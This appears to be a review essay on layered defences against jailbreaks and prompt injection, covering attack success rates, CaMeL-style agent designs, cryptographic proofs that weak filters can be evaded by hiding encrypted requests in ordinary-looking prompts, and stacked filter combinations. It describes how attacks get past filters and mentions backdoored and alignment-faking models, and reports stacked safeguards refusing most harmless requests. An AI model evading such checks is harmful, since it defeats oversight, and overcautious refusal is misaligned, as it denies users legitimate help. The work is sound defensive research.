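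Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each defence alone, which is the most important objection for layered safety. They say their attacks also got past combinations of filters, but their most useful evidence on layers comes from MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B with added training against injections. They tested MetaSecAlign and the original Llama model with the same set of extra defences. Each cell gives the search attack's success rate, followed by the median number of queries needed.

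| Added defence | Llama 3.3 | Llama 3.3 with injection training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% (14) | 96% (37) |
| Prompt Guard | 99% (22) | 95% (53.5) |
| Protect AI | 94% (22) | 94% (61) |
| MELON | 95% (13) | 84% (77) |
| Model Armor | 82% (22) | 82% (70) |
| PIGuard | 61% (45) | 64% (93) |

Except with MELON, the extra training made almost no difference to how often the attack eventually succeeded, but in every row it more than doubled the number of queries needed. The second layer mainly slowed the attacker down. This helps little against a program that can try hundreds of times, but it helps much more if another part of the system cuts the attacker off after twenty tries.

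Rando and colleagues discuss the argument that complex systems of defences may reduce failures enough, even if no part is secure. They accept that such systems have clearly protected users, but worry that outsiders can't test them properly because companies keep the details secret and change them without notice. They also accept that the average attack may well fail more often on newer models. But they argue that most models still produce harmful answers under the strongest attacks, and that a rare failure matters more as models become more capable.

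### What fifteen attempts add

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, supports the case for adaptive testing with newer models and a much smaller budget. In it, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked one another in 21 scenarios, mostly involving prompt injection or leaks of private data. In one scenario, the defending model reviews a scientific paper and the attacker controls the authors' reply. The attacker had up to 15 attempts and could see how each earlier one had failed, while the defender started afresh every time.

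| Defending model | Broken on the first attempt | Broken within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Success rates were still rising when the attempts ran out. Repetition alone could have caused the increase, so Jain and colleagues repeated three scenarios with attackers that couldn't see their earlier attempts. Those attackers succeeded in none of 36 contests, while attackers with the same number of attempts and a full record of what had happened succeeded in 13 of 36. In these scenarios, the attackers succeeded by learning from their failures.

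The team also replayed the inputs from 62 successful attacks. The inputs worked again 67% of the time on the same model, but only 12% on a different model. This helps explain why a list of old attacks is a poor test of a new system.

Two results are more encouraging for defenders. When the defending model had access to the earlier attempts, the success rate in one set of scenarios fell from 57% to 31%, although an attacker who can open a new session can avoid this. In another experiment, Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the model to distrust later additions that contradict the original material, and successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 out of 270. Attacks that relied on faked authority stopped working in two scenarios, but the paragraph made no difference in one where the attacker wanted a stored password. The overall result was better than Nasr and colleagues got from most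 prompting defences, perhaps because these attackers had 15 attempts rather than 800.

The percentages are rough because most pairings of two models had only five contests per scenario, and a broader definition of a leak would raise the number of successes from 108 to 152 out of 945. The results also depended on the attacker, with Claude succeeding in 17% of its attacks and GPT-5.4 in 5%. Jain and colleagues note that some models refuse to write certain attacks. A low success rate may therefore partly reflect refusals by the attacking model.

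### Limiting what an agent can do

All the defences so far depend on a model recognising or resisting malicious text. Developers of agents can also assume that malicious text will sometimes take control of the model, and limit the damage it can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) states that once an agent has read untrusted material, that material must be unable to trigger an action with harmful consequences.

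The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which makes its plan from the user's request alone and keeps to it. Suppose a user asks for a list of the meetings mentioned in today's email. The plan is to fetch the messages, find the meetings and show the list. If one message contains a hidden instruction to forward private files, the files aren't forwarded, because the plan has no forwarding step and the message can't add one. The message could still add a false meeting to the list.

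A fixed plan isn't enough when it includes sending email, as some plans do. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the system also checks where the data in each action came from, so it can stop a private file from going to a stranger even when sending email is allowed. The plans are written in a restricted form of Python, and some features of Python make it hard to guarantee where information will end up.

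Fixing an agent's plan in advance makes it less flexible. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) points out that such an agent may be unable to finish a task if circumstances change. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their retest because the researchers' attacks would have been certain to fail in most scenarios. They add that these designs suit only some tasks, and that a fair test would use tasks where the agent has to decide what to do from what it reads. Five of the retest's authors also helped design CaMeL, so ideally someone else would run that test.

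*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves mathematically that one defence works in simple cases. The agent permanently loses access to any tool an injection could misuse as soon as it first reads untrusted material. Under the paper's assumptions, this stops injected instructions from causing leaks that wouldn't have happened anyway. AI helped write the proofs, and proof-checking software verified every one. The guarantee covers injections that each ask for a single action on a schedule fixed in advance. It doesn't cover a model that decides when to obey after looking at a secret, or an attacker who influences the plan itself.

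In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, so the plan comes from the attacker's request. CaMeL's separation of trusted requests from untrusted material doesn't help, because the harmful request is treated as trusted. There may also be no action to block, since a chatbot with no tools can still do harm by telling someone how to make a weapon.

The nearest equivalent would be a model without the dangerous knowledge. Rando and colleagues describe attempts to remove such knowledge after training, but it is hard to remove what a weapon-maker needs without also removing what a biologist needs. As long as the model can produce the answer, the developer needs a way to tell a harmful request or answer from a harmless one.

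## A proof that some filters cannot exist

A small filter outside the model is the method that needs the least computation to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that no such filter can work for every model. For some models, an attacker can write harmful prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish from innocent ones. The proof assumes that certain mathematical puzzles take a long time to solve, as cryptographers have long believed. It concerns what is possible in principle, and the vulnerable model is a theoretical construction.

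### A letter that takes an hour to open

In the proof, the filter is like a clerk who has one minute to check each letter before passing it to the model, a resident who has all evening to read it. A sender could lock a message in a box that takes an hour to open. The clerk wouldn't have time to open it but could refuse all boxes, so the sender needs one that looks like an ordinary letter. The box represents a time-lock puzzle, which Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) also compares to a box that nobody can open early.

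Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed the puzzle in 1996. Its maker multiplies two large primes, p and q, to get n, and picks a starting number r. The solution is

r^(2^t) mod n

which means squaring r t times in a row and keeping only the remainder after division by n. Someone who knows n but not its factors apparently has to do the squarings one by one. Extra computers don't help, because each step needs the result of the one before. The maker knows p and q and can take a shortcut, which is to divide 2^t by (p − 1)(q − 1) and use the remainder as the exponent.

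Take p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, so that n = 77. The slow way gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The maker instead divides 2^10, or 1,024, by 6 × 10 and gets a remainder of 4, so the solution is 2^4, or 16. With huge primes and a very large t, the shortcut saves nearly all the work.

The proof also needs a way to disguise the harmful request. Programs that write text choose each word partly at random. Ball and colleagues take a program that writes innocent prompts and replace its random numbers with a puzzle and an encrypted harmful request. Both look random to anyone who hasn't had time to solve the puzzle, so the prompts still read like ordinary ones. The model in the proof can work backwards from the prompt to the numbers, solve the puzzle and answer the hidden request.

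Now suppose a fast filter could pick out these prompts. It could then distinguish the puzzle from random numbers in far less time than the puzzle should take to solve, which contradicts the assumption that the puzzle is secure. So if that assumption holds, no such filter exists.

### The exact result

Let M be any model and G any fast program that writes innocent prompts, provided the prompts are varied enough to leave room for a hidden message. Let t be the number of squarings in the puzzle, within limits set by the length of the cryptographic key. Ball and colleagues prove that there is a modified model, M′, and a modified prompt-writing program, G′, for which the following hold:

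- When G′ hides a harmful request in a prompt, M′ responds almost exactly as M would to the request in plain words.
- M′ behaves exactly like M on nearly all prompts from G.
- A filter whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε, for some fixed ε between 0 and 1, can do only slightly better than chance at telling the prompts of G′ from those of G.

A filter that blocked everything would stop the attack, so the theorem covers only filters that let innocent prompts through.

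An "efficient" filter here is far faster than the model, which needs at least t steps to solve the puzzle. If ε were 1/2 and t were a trillion, the theorem would cover filters that take well under a million steps. Ball and colleagues don't give ε a value, so they haven't shown that a filter with a tenth of the model's computing power must fail. Quanta Magazine's summary, that jailbreaks will always exist if safety gets fewer computational resources than capability, is therefore too broad. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, a revised version for the ICLR conference, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) also claim more than they prove when they conclude that investment in safety must at least match investment in capability.

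Other versions of the theorem cover more powerful filters, but each requires an extra condition. Several cover every polynomial-time filter, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the key length. Cryptographers usually treat slower computations as infeasible.

| What the filter does | Filters ruled out | Extra condition |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the prompt | Much faster than the model | None |
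| Checks the prompt | All polynomial-time filters | The attacker and the model share a secret key |
| Checks the prompt | All polynomial-time filters | The model has a public key, and keeps the matching private key secret |
| Rewrites or blocks the prompt | All polynomial-time filters limited to certain edits | The attacker and the model share a secret key, and a hidden watermark can survive those edits |
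| Checks the prompt and answer | All polynomial-time filters, even slower than the model | Recognising harm can take far longer than the filter has |

The versions with keys rely on more familiar cryptography than time-lock puzzles, but they require a model that someone has set up to decrypt attackers' messages. This threat is less likely than a user acting alone.

The output theorem is limited in a different way, because Ball and colleagues construct both a model that hides harmful content in harmless-looking answers and a measure of harm that includes the hidden content. Neither the model nor the filter has access to this measure, which represents what happens when someone acts on the answer. Ball and colleagues' example of hard-to-spot harm is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of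 Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates the theorem in a more general framework, with harm as a yes-or-no verdict instead of a score.

Ball and colleagues concede that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. In the input theorem, the model solves the puzzle and then answers in plain language, so an output filter may well catch an answer that contains working malware. The input theorem alone therefore doesn't defeat a layered system that also checks answers. To get past both filters, an attacker would need a model that also disguises its answers in a way the user can undo. Combining the two constructions could presumably produce one.

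### How realistic the premises are

Nobody has proved that repeated squaring has no shortcut for anyone who doesn't know the factors, but decades of experience support the assumption. A large quantum computer would break this puzzle. Newer puzzles based on lattice problems might resist one, although Ball and colleagues leave open whether their proof works with every time-lock puzzle.

The premise that filters are weaker than models fits current practice. Llama Guard 4, one of Meta's filters, has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial models. A bigger filter would add cost and delay.

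The least realistic part of the proof is M′, an ordinary model with an added routine that looks for hidden puzzles and solves them. Ball and colleagues accept that this may seem contrived, but reply that an outsider who can't inspect a model needs a filter that works whatever the model contains, so one bad model is enough to rule out a guarantee. This is a good argument against relying on a regulator's filter or one sold for use with any model, but it is weaker when a developer filters a model it trained itself.

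They also point out that contrived weaknesses have turned into real ones. In 2016 an attacker used a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical to steal more than $60 million through Ethereum, a system for running financial contracts as code. Quanta Magazine reports that in 2025 researchers inspired by the theorem got forbidden answers from several commercial chatbots by exploiting the gap between filter and model. Ordinary models can therefore have a similar weakness that nobody built in. But that attack used no real cryptography, so a better filter of the same size might be able to stop it.

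### What each way out costs

A developer could make the filter as powerful as the model. The filter could then solve the puzzle too, but it would have to look for one in every prompt, because it can't tell in advance which prompts contain one. This could roughly double the computation, and users would wait longer for answers. Ball and colleagues add that someone would then have to make sure the filter was safe, and that a developer with a trustworthy model of equal ability could use it in place of the original. The last objection is stronger when the developer distrusts the whole model than when the worry is jailbreaks, because a model may judge requests well and still be tricked into answering. Equal power also doesn't help if the attacker and the model share a key.

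The theorem also doesn't cover defences that read the model's internal states. It applies to filters that can query the model during training but can't see its weights in use. An activation probe can examine the model's states after the model has solved the puzzle, so the probe doesn't have to solve it itself. Ball and colleagues conclude that government auditors should have access to models' internals.

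Outside companies and regulators often don't have access to a model's internals, and a probe trained on one model generally won't work on another. The theorem doesn't show that probes succeed, only that the proof doesn't apply to them. A probe can catch a hidden request only if the request leaves a trace it can detect, and Anthropic has measured how well this works on its own models. A model's developer may also have hidden a backdoor in it. SoS-VO's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes a proof that such backdoors can be as hard to detect as modern encryption is to break, although the proof concentrates on relatively simple models.

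A filter that blocks anything it can't decode would stop prompts that look like gibberish, but the prompts in the proof look like ordinary writing. To stop those, the filter would have to refuse ordinary prompts as well. A company could instead accept only a short list of approved questions, which would leave no room for a hidden message. That may suit a bank's help page, but it would remove most of what people use a chatbot for.

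Refusing more can also cause harm. Amer, Kinczel and Long argue in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) that a filter may withhold a warning or remedy that someone needs. For example, a filter that refused every question about poisons would turn away a parent whose child had just swallowed poison.

### Limits with other assumptions

Refusal training also has a theoretical limit. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf and colleagues (2023) prove that if training makes a behaviour less likely without removing it, some prompt can still trigger it. Within their framework, longer prompts can make the behaviour more likely. The proof doesn't depend on cryptography or a specially built model, but it concerns a model without a filter. The triggering prompt might be so long or strange that even a simple filter would block it.

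Even combined, the two results don't show that training and a filter must fail together. Wolf and colleagues don't prove that the triggering prompts look innocent, and Ball and colleagues get innocent-looking prompts only by constructing a model that can decode them.

Amer and colleagues prove a limit on filters that no amount of computing power can remove. If a model can produce every possible finite text, a filter can block all forbidden answers and allow all permitted ones only if some algorithm can always decide which are which. For some rules, no such algorithm exists. One example is a ban on programs that would ever perform a harmful action, because there is no general way to predict everything a program will do.

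The proof depends on its assumption about every possible text. Real models have a maximum answer length, and for any fixed maximum a perfect filter exists in principle, even if nobody knows how to build it. A monitor can also perfectly enforce a list of forbidden actions if it sees every action an agent attempts and can block it. That supports limiting agents' actions, as CaMeL does, but it doesn't help with chatbots that have no tools.

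*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) studies defences that rewrite prompts before the model sees them. It proves, with every step checked by software, that no such defence can at once leave safe prompts unchanged, treat similar prompts similarly, and make every result safe. Suppose each prompt has a danger score, and anything below 5 is safe. If the defence leaves prompts scoring 4.9, 4.99 and so on unchanged, it can't suddenly change the one that scores exactly 5, so that prompt stays unsafe. The proof doesn't apply to filters that block prompts, because they can treat nearly identical prompts differently. It also doesn't cover output filters or combinations of defences.

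### What remains to be measured

Ball and colleagues' theorem is good evidence against any claim that a much weaker external filter will stop every jailbreak on every model. It doesn't give the success rate of real attackers, or the time and money they would need. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, looked for a limit in practice. They found that the rate of harmful answers fell as filters used more computing power, but levelled off above zero. Because they identified harm by keywords, some of the remaining answers may have been harmless but contained suspicious words.

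Amer and colleagues explain why even a low average error rate isn't enough. Suppose attackers make a share a of all requests, succeed with probability s, and cause a loss of at least L each time. If no other request reduces the total loss, then

expected loss per request ≥ a × s × L

If one request in 100,000 comes from an attacker, one attack in 100 succeeds and each success costs $10 million, the expected loss is at least $1 per request. A filter could have an excellent record on ordinary traffic and still leave s, the share of attacks that succeed, high. The impossibility proofs rule out a general guarantee that s is zero, but s could still be one in ten or one in a billion for a particular system. Finding out which requires testing that system.

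## Fifteen defences tested alone and in combination

A developer who wants several layers still has to decide which ones to use. Chu and colleagues switched on all eight of their defences at once, so their results don't show whether three or four would have worked as well. Luo and Han studied 15 defences and 19 attacks, and measured how much protection 29 combinations gave. Their framework, CASCADE, covers three kinds of safeguard that a developer can add without retraining the model: an input filter, a change to the prompt, and an output filter.

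### Choosing a stack in four steps

Luo and Han first chose the attacks, assuming an attacker who is the user, sends single messages and sees only the text of the answers. They sorted 19 attacks into five families, gave every attack in a family the same query budget (between 5 and 80 queries per goal) and ran them all on six undefended models. As a baseline, they also sent the harmful requests unchanged, with the same budgets. Prompts that give the model a persona did worse than this baseline on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so they dropped that whole family. On the old model Vicuna-7B, repeating the plain request up to 80 times achieved 98% of the goals, more than any attack in which a language model writes the prompts.

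The researchers kept five attacks. Adaptive and DSN add previously tuned text, and Refusal Suppression restricts how the model may phrase its answer. SequentialBreak hides the request in a longer series of tasks, and ReNeLLM uses a language model to rewrite the request.

The researchers then discarded defences that made ordinary answers much worse. They measured this with AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge model picks the better of two answers to an everyday request. They compared configurations with the same number of defences and kept the four that preserved the most usefulness. They dropped OpenAI's moderation service as an output filter because it reduced usefulness by 16.6%.

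In the third step, Luo and Han ran the surviving defences against the five attacks, one stage at a time. They used Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5, which are so easy to jailbreak that any improvement shows clearly. Finally, they combined the best configurations from different stages and tested those combinations.

They measure security as the average reduction in attack success over the five attacks, calculated the same way as Xu and colleagues' defence success rate. A goal counts as broken if any attempt within the budget succeeds. Usefulness is the percentage change in the share of AlpacaEval comparisons the model wins, averaged over three models. Delay is the extra time Llama 3.1 8B takes to answer an ordinary request.

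### Single defences against combinations

| Stage | Safeguards | Reduction in attack success | Change in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Prompt Guard 2 | 54.0% | −0.8% |
| Input | gpt-oss-safeguard | 70.1% | −6.7% |
| Input | WildGuard | 79.9% | −9.6% |
| Input | Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard | 82.3% | −7.0% |
| Input | All four input filters | 95.4% | −11.5% |
| Prompt | SelfReminder | 18.1% | −6.7% |
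| Output | Llama Guard 3 | 67.0% | −4.1% |
| Output | WildGuard | 70.8% | −6.8% |
| Output | Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard | 83.7% | −7.4% |
| Output | All four output filters | 87.6% | −9.1% |
| Two stages | Input pair, then output pair | 94.6% | −7.8% |
| Three stages | Input pair, SelfReminder, three output filters | 97.4% | −9.2% |

WildGuard on the input was the best single defence, but it left about a fifth of attack success in place. The three-stage stack left only 2.6% and reduced usefulness slightly less than WildGuard did alone. Luo and Han recommend the three-stage stack for systems where security matters most. Another stack they tried was more secure, cutting attack success by 98.2%, but it reduced usefulness by 14.3%.

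Prompt changes were the weakest of the three stages. SelfReminder was the most effective prompt change. RPO, which Nasr and colleagues had beaten with adaptive attacks, reduced attack success by only 2.2% here, so even ready-made attacks got past it.

The average for the output filters doesn't show how badly they did against SequentialBreak, which got past all four of them for 53% of the goals on Vicuna-7B. No other attack managed more than 5%. The four input filters held SequentialBreak to 6%, but ReNeLLM succeeded against them 10% of the time, compared with 3% against the output filters. Each stage therefore covered much of what the other missed, and in the three-stage stack both attacks succeeded 5% of the time.

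### The price in time, size and blocked requests

The three-stage stack added 2.16 seconds to an ordinary answer, compared with 0.48 seconds for the two-stage stack. Most of the difference comes from GuardReasoner, an output filter that reasons about a conversation before giving a verdict. When Luo and Han added it to the output pair, the delay rose from 0.13 to 1.85 seconds, while the reduction in attack success rose only from 83.7% to 86.7%. Whether the gain justifies the delay depends on the product. Many people would notice an extra two seconds in a chat, but nobody would mind the delay when a report takes ten minutes to write.

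The safeguards in the three-stage stack have 43.1 billion parameters in total, about six times as many as Vicuna-7B. Ball and colleagues' theorem concerned filters much weaker than the model, and most companies couldn't afford to run filters stronger than their largest models. For developers with little memory to spare, Luo and Han recommend using Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard on the input. Together they have 7.1 billion parameters, add no measurable delay and reduce attack success by 86.7%.

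Luo and Han then tested their three recommended stacks on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, using 200 goals from HarmBench. They also measured false positives on XSTest, 250 harmless prompts close to the boundary of what a model should refuse. Neither model refused any of these prompts without the added safeguards.

| Model | Stack | Reduction in attack success | Change in usefulness | False positive rate |
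|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Three stages | 100.0% | +1.4% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Two stages | 92.3% | −1.9% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Small input pair | 90.4% | −6.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Three stages | 96.3% | −0.5% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Two stages | 96.1% | −2.5% | 7.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Small input pair | 84.8% | −10.1% | 1.2% |

The stacks still work on models that Luo and Han didn't use to choose them, but the averages are a poor way to compare the stacks. On GPT-5.4-mini, the two-stage stack allowed three successes across all five attacks and the small pair allowed 44, yet their average scores are 92.3% and 90.4%. The average weights every attack equally, so a fall from four successes to one counts as only a 75% reduction and lowers the score of an excellent stack.

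The combinations also ranked differently on XSTest refusals and everyday usefulness. The small pair blocked the fewest XSTest prompts but reduced usefulness on everyday requests the most. The three-stage stack blocked up to 8% of the XSTest prompts, but GPT-5.4-mini's everyday answers improved slightly, perhaps because SelfReminder led the model to write more clearly. Luo and Han consider the blocked prompts extreme cases, such as a question about a fictional character's credit card. A bank could accept those refusals, but a service for novelists or security researchers would receive such requests every day.

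### How hard the attackers tried

All these percentages come from attacks that were not designed to beat the filters. Luo and Han selected the attacks for their success on undefended models, so they may have missed one that is mediocre in general but good at beating a particular filter. Even the attack called Adaptive used a fixed template and ending. The study also leaves out attacks that spread a request over a conversation, which the best defence in Xu and colleagues' tests had trouble stopping.

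The equal budgets apply only within each family. SequentialBreak had 36 queries per goal and Refusal Suppression had five, which exaggerates the gap between them but doesn't fully explain it. In an average run of three queries, SequentialBreak still got past all four output filters on Vicuna-7B for 13.5% of the goals, while Refusal Suppression never did in five.

Luo and Han left out the most capable commercial models because the attacks almost never worked on them in trial runs, so the study can't show how much extra filters would add to those models. The search for the best stack was also incomplete. Luo and Han chose the best performers at each stage and then combined them, and they note that two configurations that did poorly alone might work better together.

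The last few percentage points are uncertain for another reason. Luo and Han labelled a sample of answers, deliberately including many doubtful ones. Their automated judge matched their labels 90% of the time on defended systems. The judge's mistakes add up over as many as 80 attempts per goal, so a stack that seems to let through 3% of goals may let through fewer.

### The arithmetic of layers

The miss rates of independent safeguards multiply, so if several safeguards cut attack success by r1, r2, r3 and so on, together they should cut it by

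1 − (1 − r1) × (1 − r2) × (1 − r3) × ...

Individually, the four output filters cut attack success by 67.0%, 70.8%, 15.8% and 67.2%. If they failed independently, the share getting through all four would be 0.330 × 0.292 × 0.842 × 0.328 = 0.027, a 97.3% reduction. The measured reduction was 87.6%, so 12.4% got through, more than four times the predicted share.

The table repeats the calculation for other combinations. This comparison is only an illustration based on Luo and Han's published averages, and they don't make it themselves.

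| Combination | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Four output filters | 97.3% | 87.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on the output | 90.4% | 83.7% |
| SelfReminder, then that output pair | 86.7% | 83.7% |
| Input pair, then output pair | 97.1% | 94.6% |
| Perplexity filter and Prompt Guard 2 on the input | 62.8% | 69.6% |

Putting SelfReminder in front of the output pair made answers less useful without improving security, since the pair scored 83.7% either way. Filters at different stages came much closer to the ideal than filters at the same stage. The perplexity filter and Prompt Guard 2 did better together than statistical independence would predict.

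This last result shows the problem with applying the formula to averages. The perplexity filter stopped nearly all DSN attacks, whose prompts contain odd strings of text, but none of the Adaptive or Refusal Suppression attacks. Prompt Guard 2 stopped all of those. Two filters together will block more than the formula predicts if they specialise in different attacks, and less if they are weak against the same one. The output filters blocked less than predicted mainly because all four were weak against SequentialBreak.

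Counting a goal as broken if any of many attempts succeeds also distorts the comparison, in either direction. For SequentialBreak on Vicuna-7B, the four output filters individually let through 97%, 65%, 100% and 90% of goals within 36 queries. If the filters failed independently, 57% of goals would get past all four. The measured figure was 53%, so the filters look slightly better than independent. With only three queries, however, the expected figure is 7% and the measured one was 13.5%, so the filters seem to miss the same attempts. The longer test hides this overlap because a goal counts as broken for two filters even if they missed different attempts, in which case stacking them would have stopped every attempt.

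When goals differ in difficulty, repeated attempts can create the opposite illusion, that the filters share a weakness even if they failed independently on each attempt. This happens because, after enough attempts, prompts for easy goals have got past every filter and prompts for hard goals have got past none. To find out whether the failures are independent, a tester would have to record what every filter did with every prompt.

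### Why safeguards miss the same attacks

With such records, a tester can replace the assumption of independence with a measured correlation. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two safeguards that check the same input. If they miss attacks with probabilities p1 and p2, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

chance that both miss = p1 × p2 + ρ × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2))

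If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, 1% of attacks get past both when ρ is 0, 5.5% when ρ is 0.5, and 10% when ρ is 1. A moderate correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the benefit of the second filter. The second filter still helps unless it misses everything the first one misses.

Correlation has several possible sources. Two classifiers trained on the same examples will tend to miss the same kinds of attack. Classifiers with different training can still miss the same attacks, for instance if neither can process the language of the request. Two filters may also measure the same thing, as two perplexity filters with different settings do. An activation probe might supply a new signal, and Anthropic has measured how far its probes and classifiers differ.

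Alotaibi and Ahmed found that much of the correlation between safeguards may arise because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. They tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, including a Llama Guard model, two activation probes and a perplexity filter, running a search attack separately against each with 100 harmful requests. Excluding Llama Guard, which blocked almost everything, correlations between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. When they ran the same attack repeatedly on the model with no safeguard, the runs were also correlated, at 0.62 on average. Once they adjusted for how easy each request was to get answered, the average correlation between safeguards fell from 0.59 to 0.17.

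In a repeat of the experiment on a version of Llama 2 that refuses more readily, the difficulty of the requests explained only about a third of the correlation, and too few attacks succeeded for a reliable comparison with the undefended model. So the finding may not carry over to well-trained models. It still suggests that any test of whether two safeguards fail together should include a run with no safeguard.

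This check also revealed two safeguards that a count of layers would have included even though they blocked none of the attack prompts. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave all seven safeguards the same 800 prompts, the perplexity filter and one of the probes had a correlation of exactly 1 because both let every prompt through. The researchers had set both to block only 1% of ordinary instructions, and that setting was too lenient to catch this attack.

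### Common causes in other kinds of engineering

Reliability engineers call this problem a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several components that were supposed to back each other up. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives the example of a DC-10 airliner whose three hydraulic lines all ran through the same part of the fuselage. An accident that destroyed that part cut all three lines.

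*An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) defines such failures in software by a shared cause and a mechanism that couples the components. For two jailbreak filters, the cause might be a new style of attack and the coupling might be shared training data. A developer usually can't prevent the cause, since attackers supply it, but can reduce the coupling by choosing filters with different training data and methods.

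Rausand and Lundteigen note in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that the nuclear industry developed much of this field and that its first guideline appeared in 1975. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns that common causes can account for much of the failure in highly redundant systems, and counts the Three Mile Island accident as an example.

A standard approximation shows why adding components stops helping. As ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains, engineers attribute a fraction β of each component's failures to common causes and treat the rest as independent. If each of n filters misses a share p of attacks, then roughly

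chance that all miss = β × p + ((1 − β) × p)^n

Suppose each filter misses 10% of attacks (p), and 10% of those misses have causes common to all the filters (β). Two filters together then miss about 1.8% of attacks, three miss 1.07%, and ten still miss 1%. Three independent filters would miss only 0.1%. Because the common causes keep the miss rate from falling below 1%, after the second or third filter it makes more sense to reduce β than to add more filters. These figures are invented, and nobody has established a value of β for jailbreak filters. An attacker who looks for a common weakness would presumably raise β.

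### Shared failures among alignment methods

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai apply the same reasoning to methods for making AI systems want the right things. They check seven real or proposed methods against seven conditions that could defeat them, such as sudden jumps in AI capability or a model that pretends to be aligned. Three of the methods fit easily into the way companies already train models: people rate the model's answers, an AI rates them according to written rules, or a stronger model learns from the judgements of a weaker one. Dung and Mai conclude that using human ratings is vulnerable to five of the seven conditions, and the other two methods to the same five plus collusion between AI systems. For example, all three depend on answers being easier to judge than to produce.

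Other methods share fewer weaknesses. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, has many weaknesses but could expose a model that is only pretending. Representation engineering, which changes a model's internal states directly, might be fooled by such a model but doesn't depend on anyone's ability to judge answers. Dung and Mai think the two could cover most of each other's gaps if researchers can get them to work together. They conclude that a less reliable method with unusual weaknesses can add more to a layered system than a more reliable one with common weaknesses. The perplexity filter in CASCADE is an example: it was weak by itself but added far more than expected when combined with Prompt Guard 2.

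Their comparison is based on argument, and they call it highly exploratory. It marks each condition yes or no, which doesn't show how likely the condition is or whether two vulnerable methods would fail on the same occasion. The comparison also concerns models with bad aims of their own, which is a different danger from a user jailbreaking a model.

### When another layer makes things worse

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that an unnecessary layer can do harm as well as waste resources. After the September 2001 attacks, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites, but Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards might make the sites less secure.

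One of Sagan's reasons is that every added component can also bring down the whole system. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* explains this with aircraft engines. Suppose an aircraft can fly on one engine, and each engine has a 1% chance of stopping during a flight and a 1-in-100,000 chance of a fire that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of disaster is about 12 in 100,000. A third engine lowers it to about 3, but a fourth raises it to 4, because it increases the risk of fire more than it reduces the risk of losing all power. At a nuclear site, the equivalent of the fire risk is that any new guard might secretly work for terrorists.

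Sagan's other two reasons are that people take less care when they know others are checking too, and take more risks when they feel protected. Both could affect the people in charge of classifiers, though not the classifiers themselves. A team could leave a weak filter unrepaired because there is another behind it, or a company could release a riskier model because it trusts the stack.

Critics accepted the mechanisms but questioned the size of their effects. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, thought Sagan had exaggerated the drawbacks. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed that the results depend heavily on the assumptions. In Sagan's example of people taking less care, a lone guard is 75% effective and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn instead assumed that each extra guard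 lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current value, and the force became far more effective than in Sagan's version and never collapsed. A larger force can also have guards work in pairs, which protects against a traitor.

The clearest harm from layering jailbreak safeguards falls on ordinary users. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested their seven safeguards on 100 harmless requests. The model refused 8% of them without any safeguard. When the safeguards ran separately, 60% of the requests were refused under at least one of them. The complete stack refused 83%, including 23 requests that no single safeguard had refused. One safeguard adds cautionary instructions and another rewords the request, and together they apparently made the model refuse requests that neither would have stopped alone. The stack also refused 398 of 400 harmless requests that sound risky.

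This was an extreme system on an old model, and Luo and Han's false positive rate of 8% shows that careful selection avoids the worst results. But nobody could have predicted the 83% from testing the parts separately. Norman says that when security measures get in the way of work, the most dedicated workers find ways round them. Someone whose chatbot refuses most reasonable requests may well switch to one with no filters.

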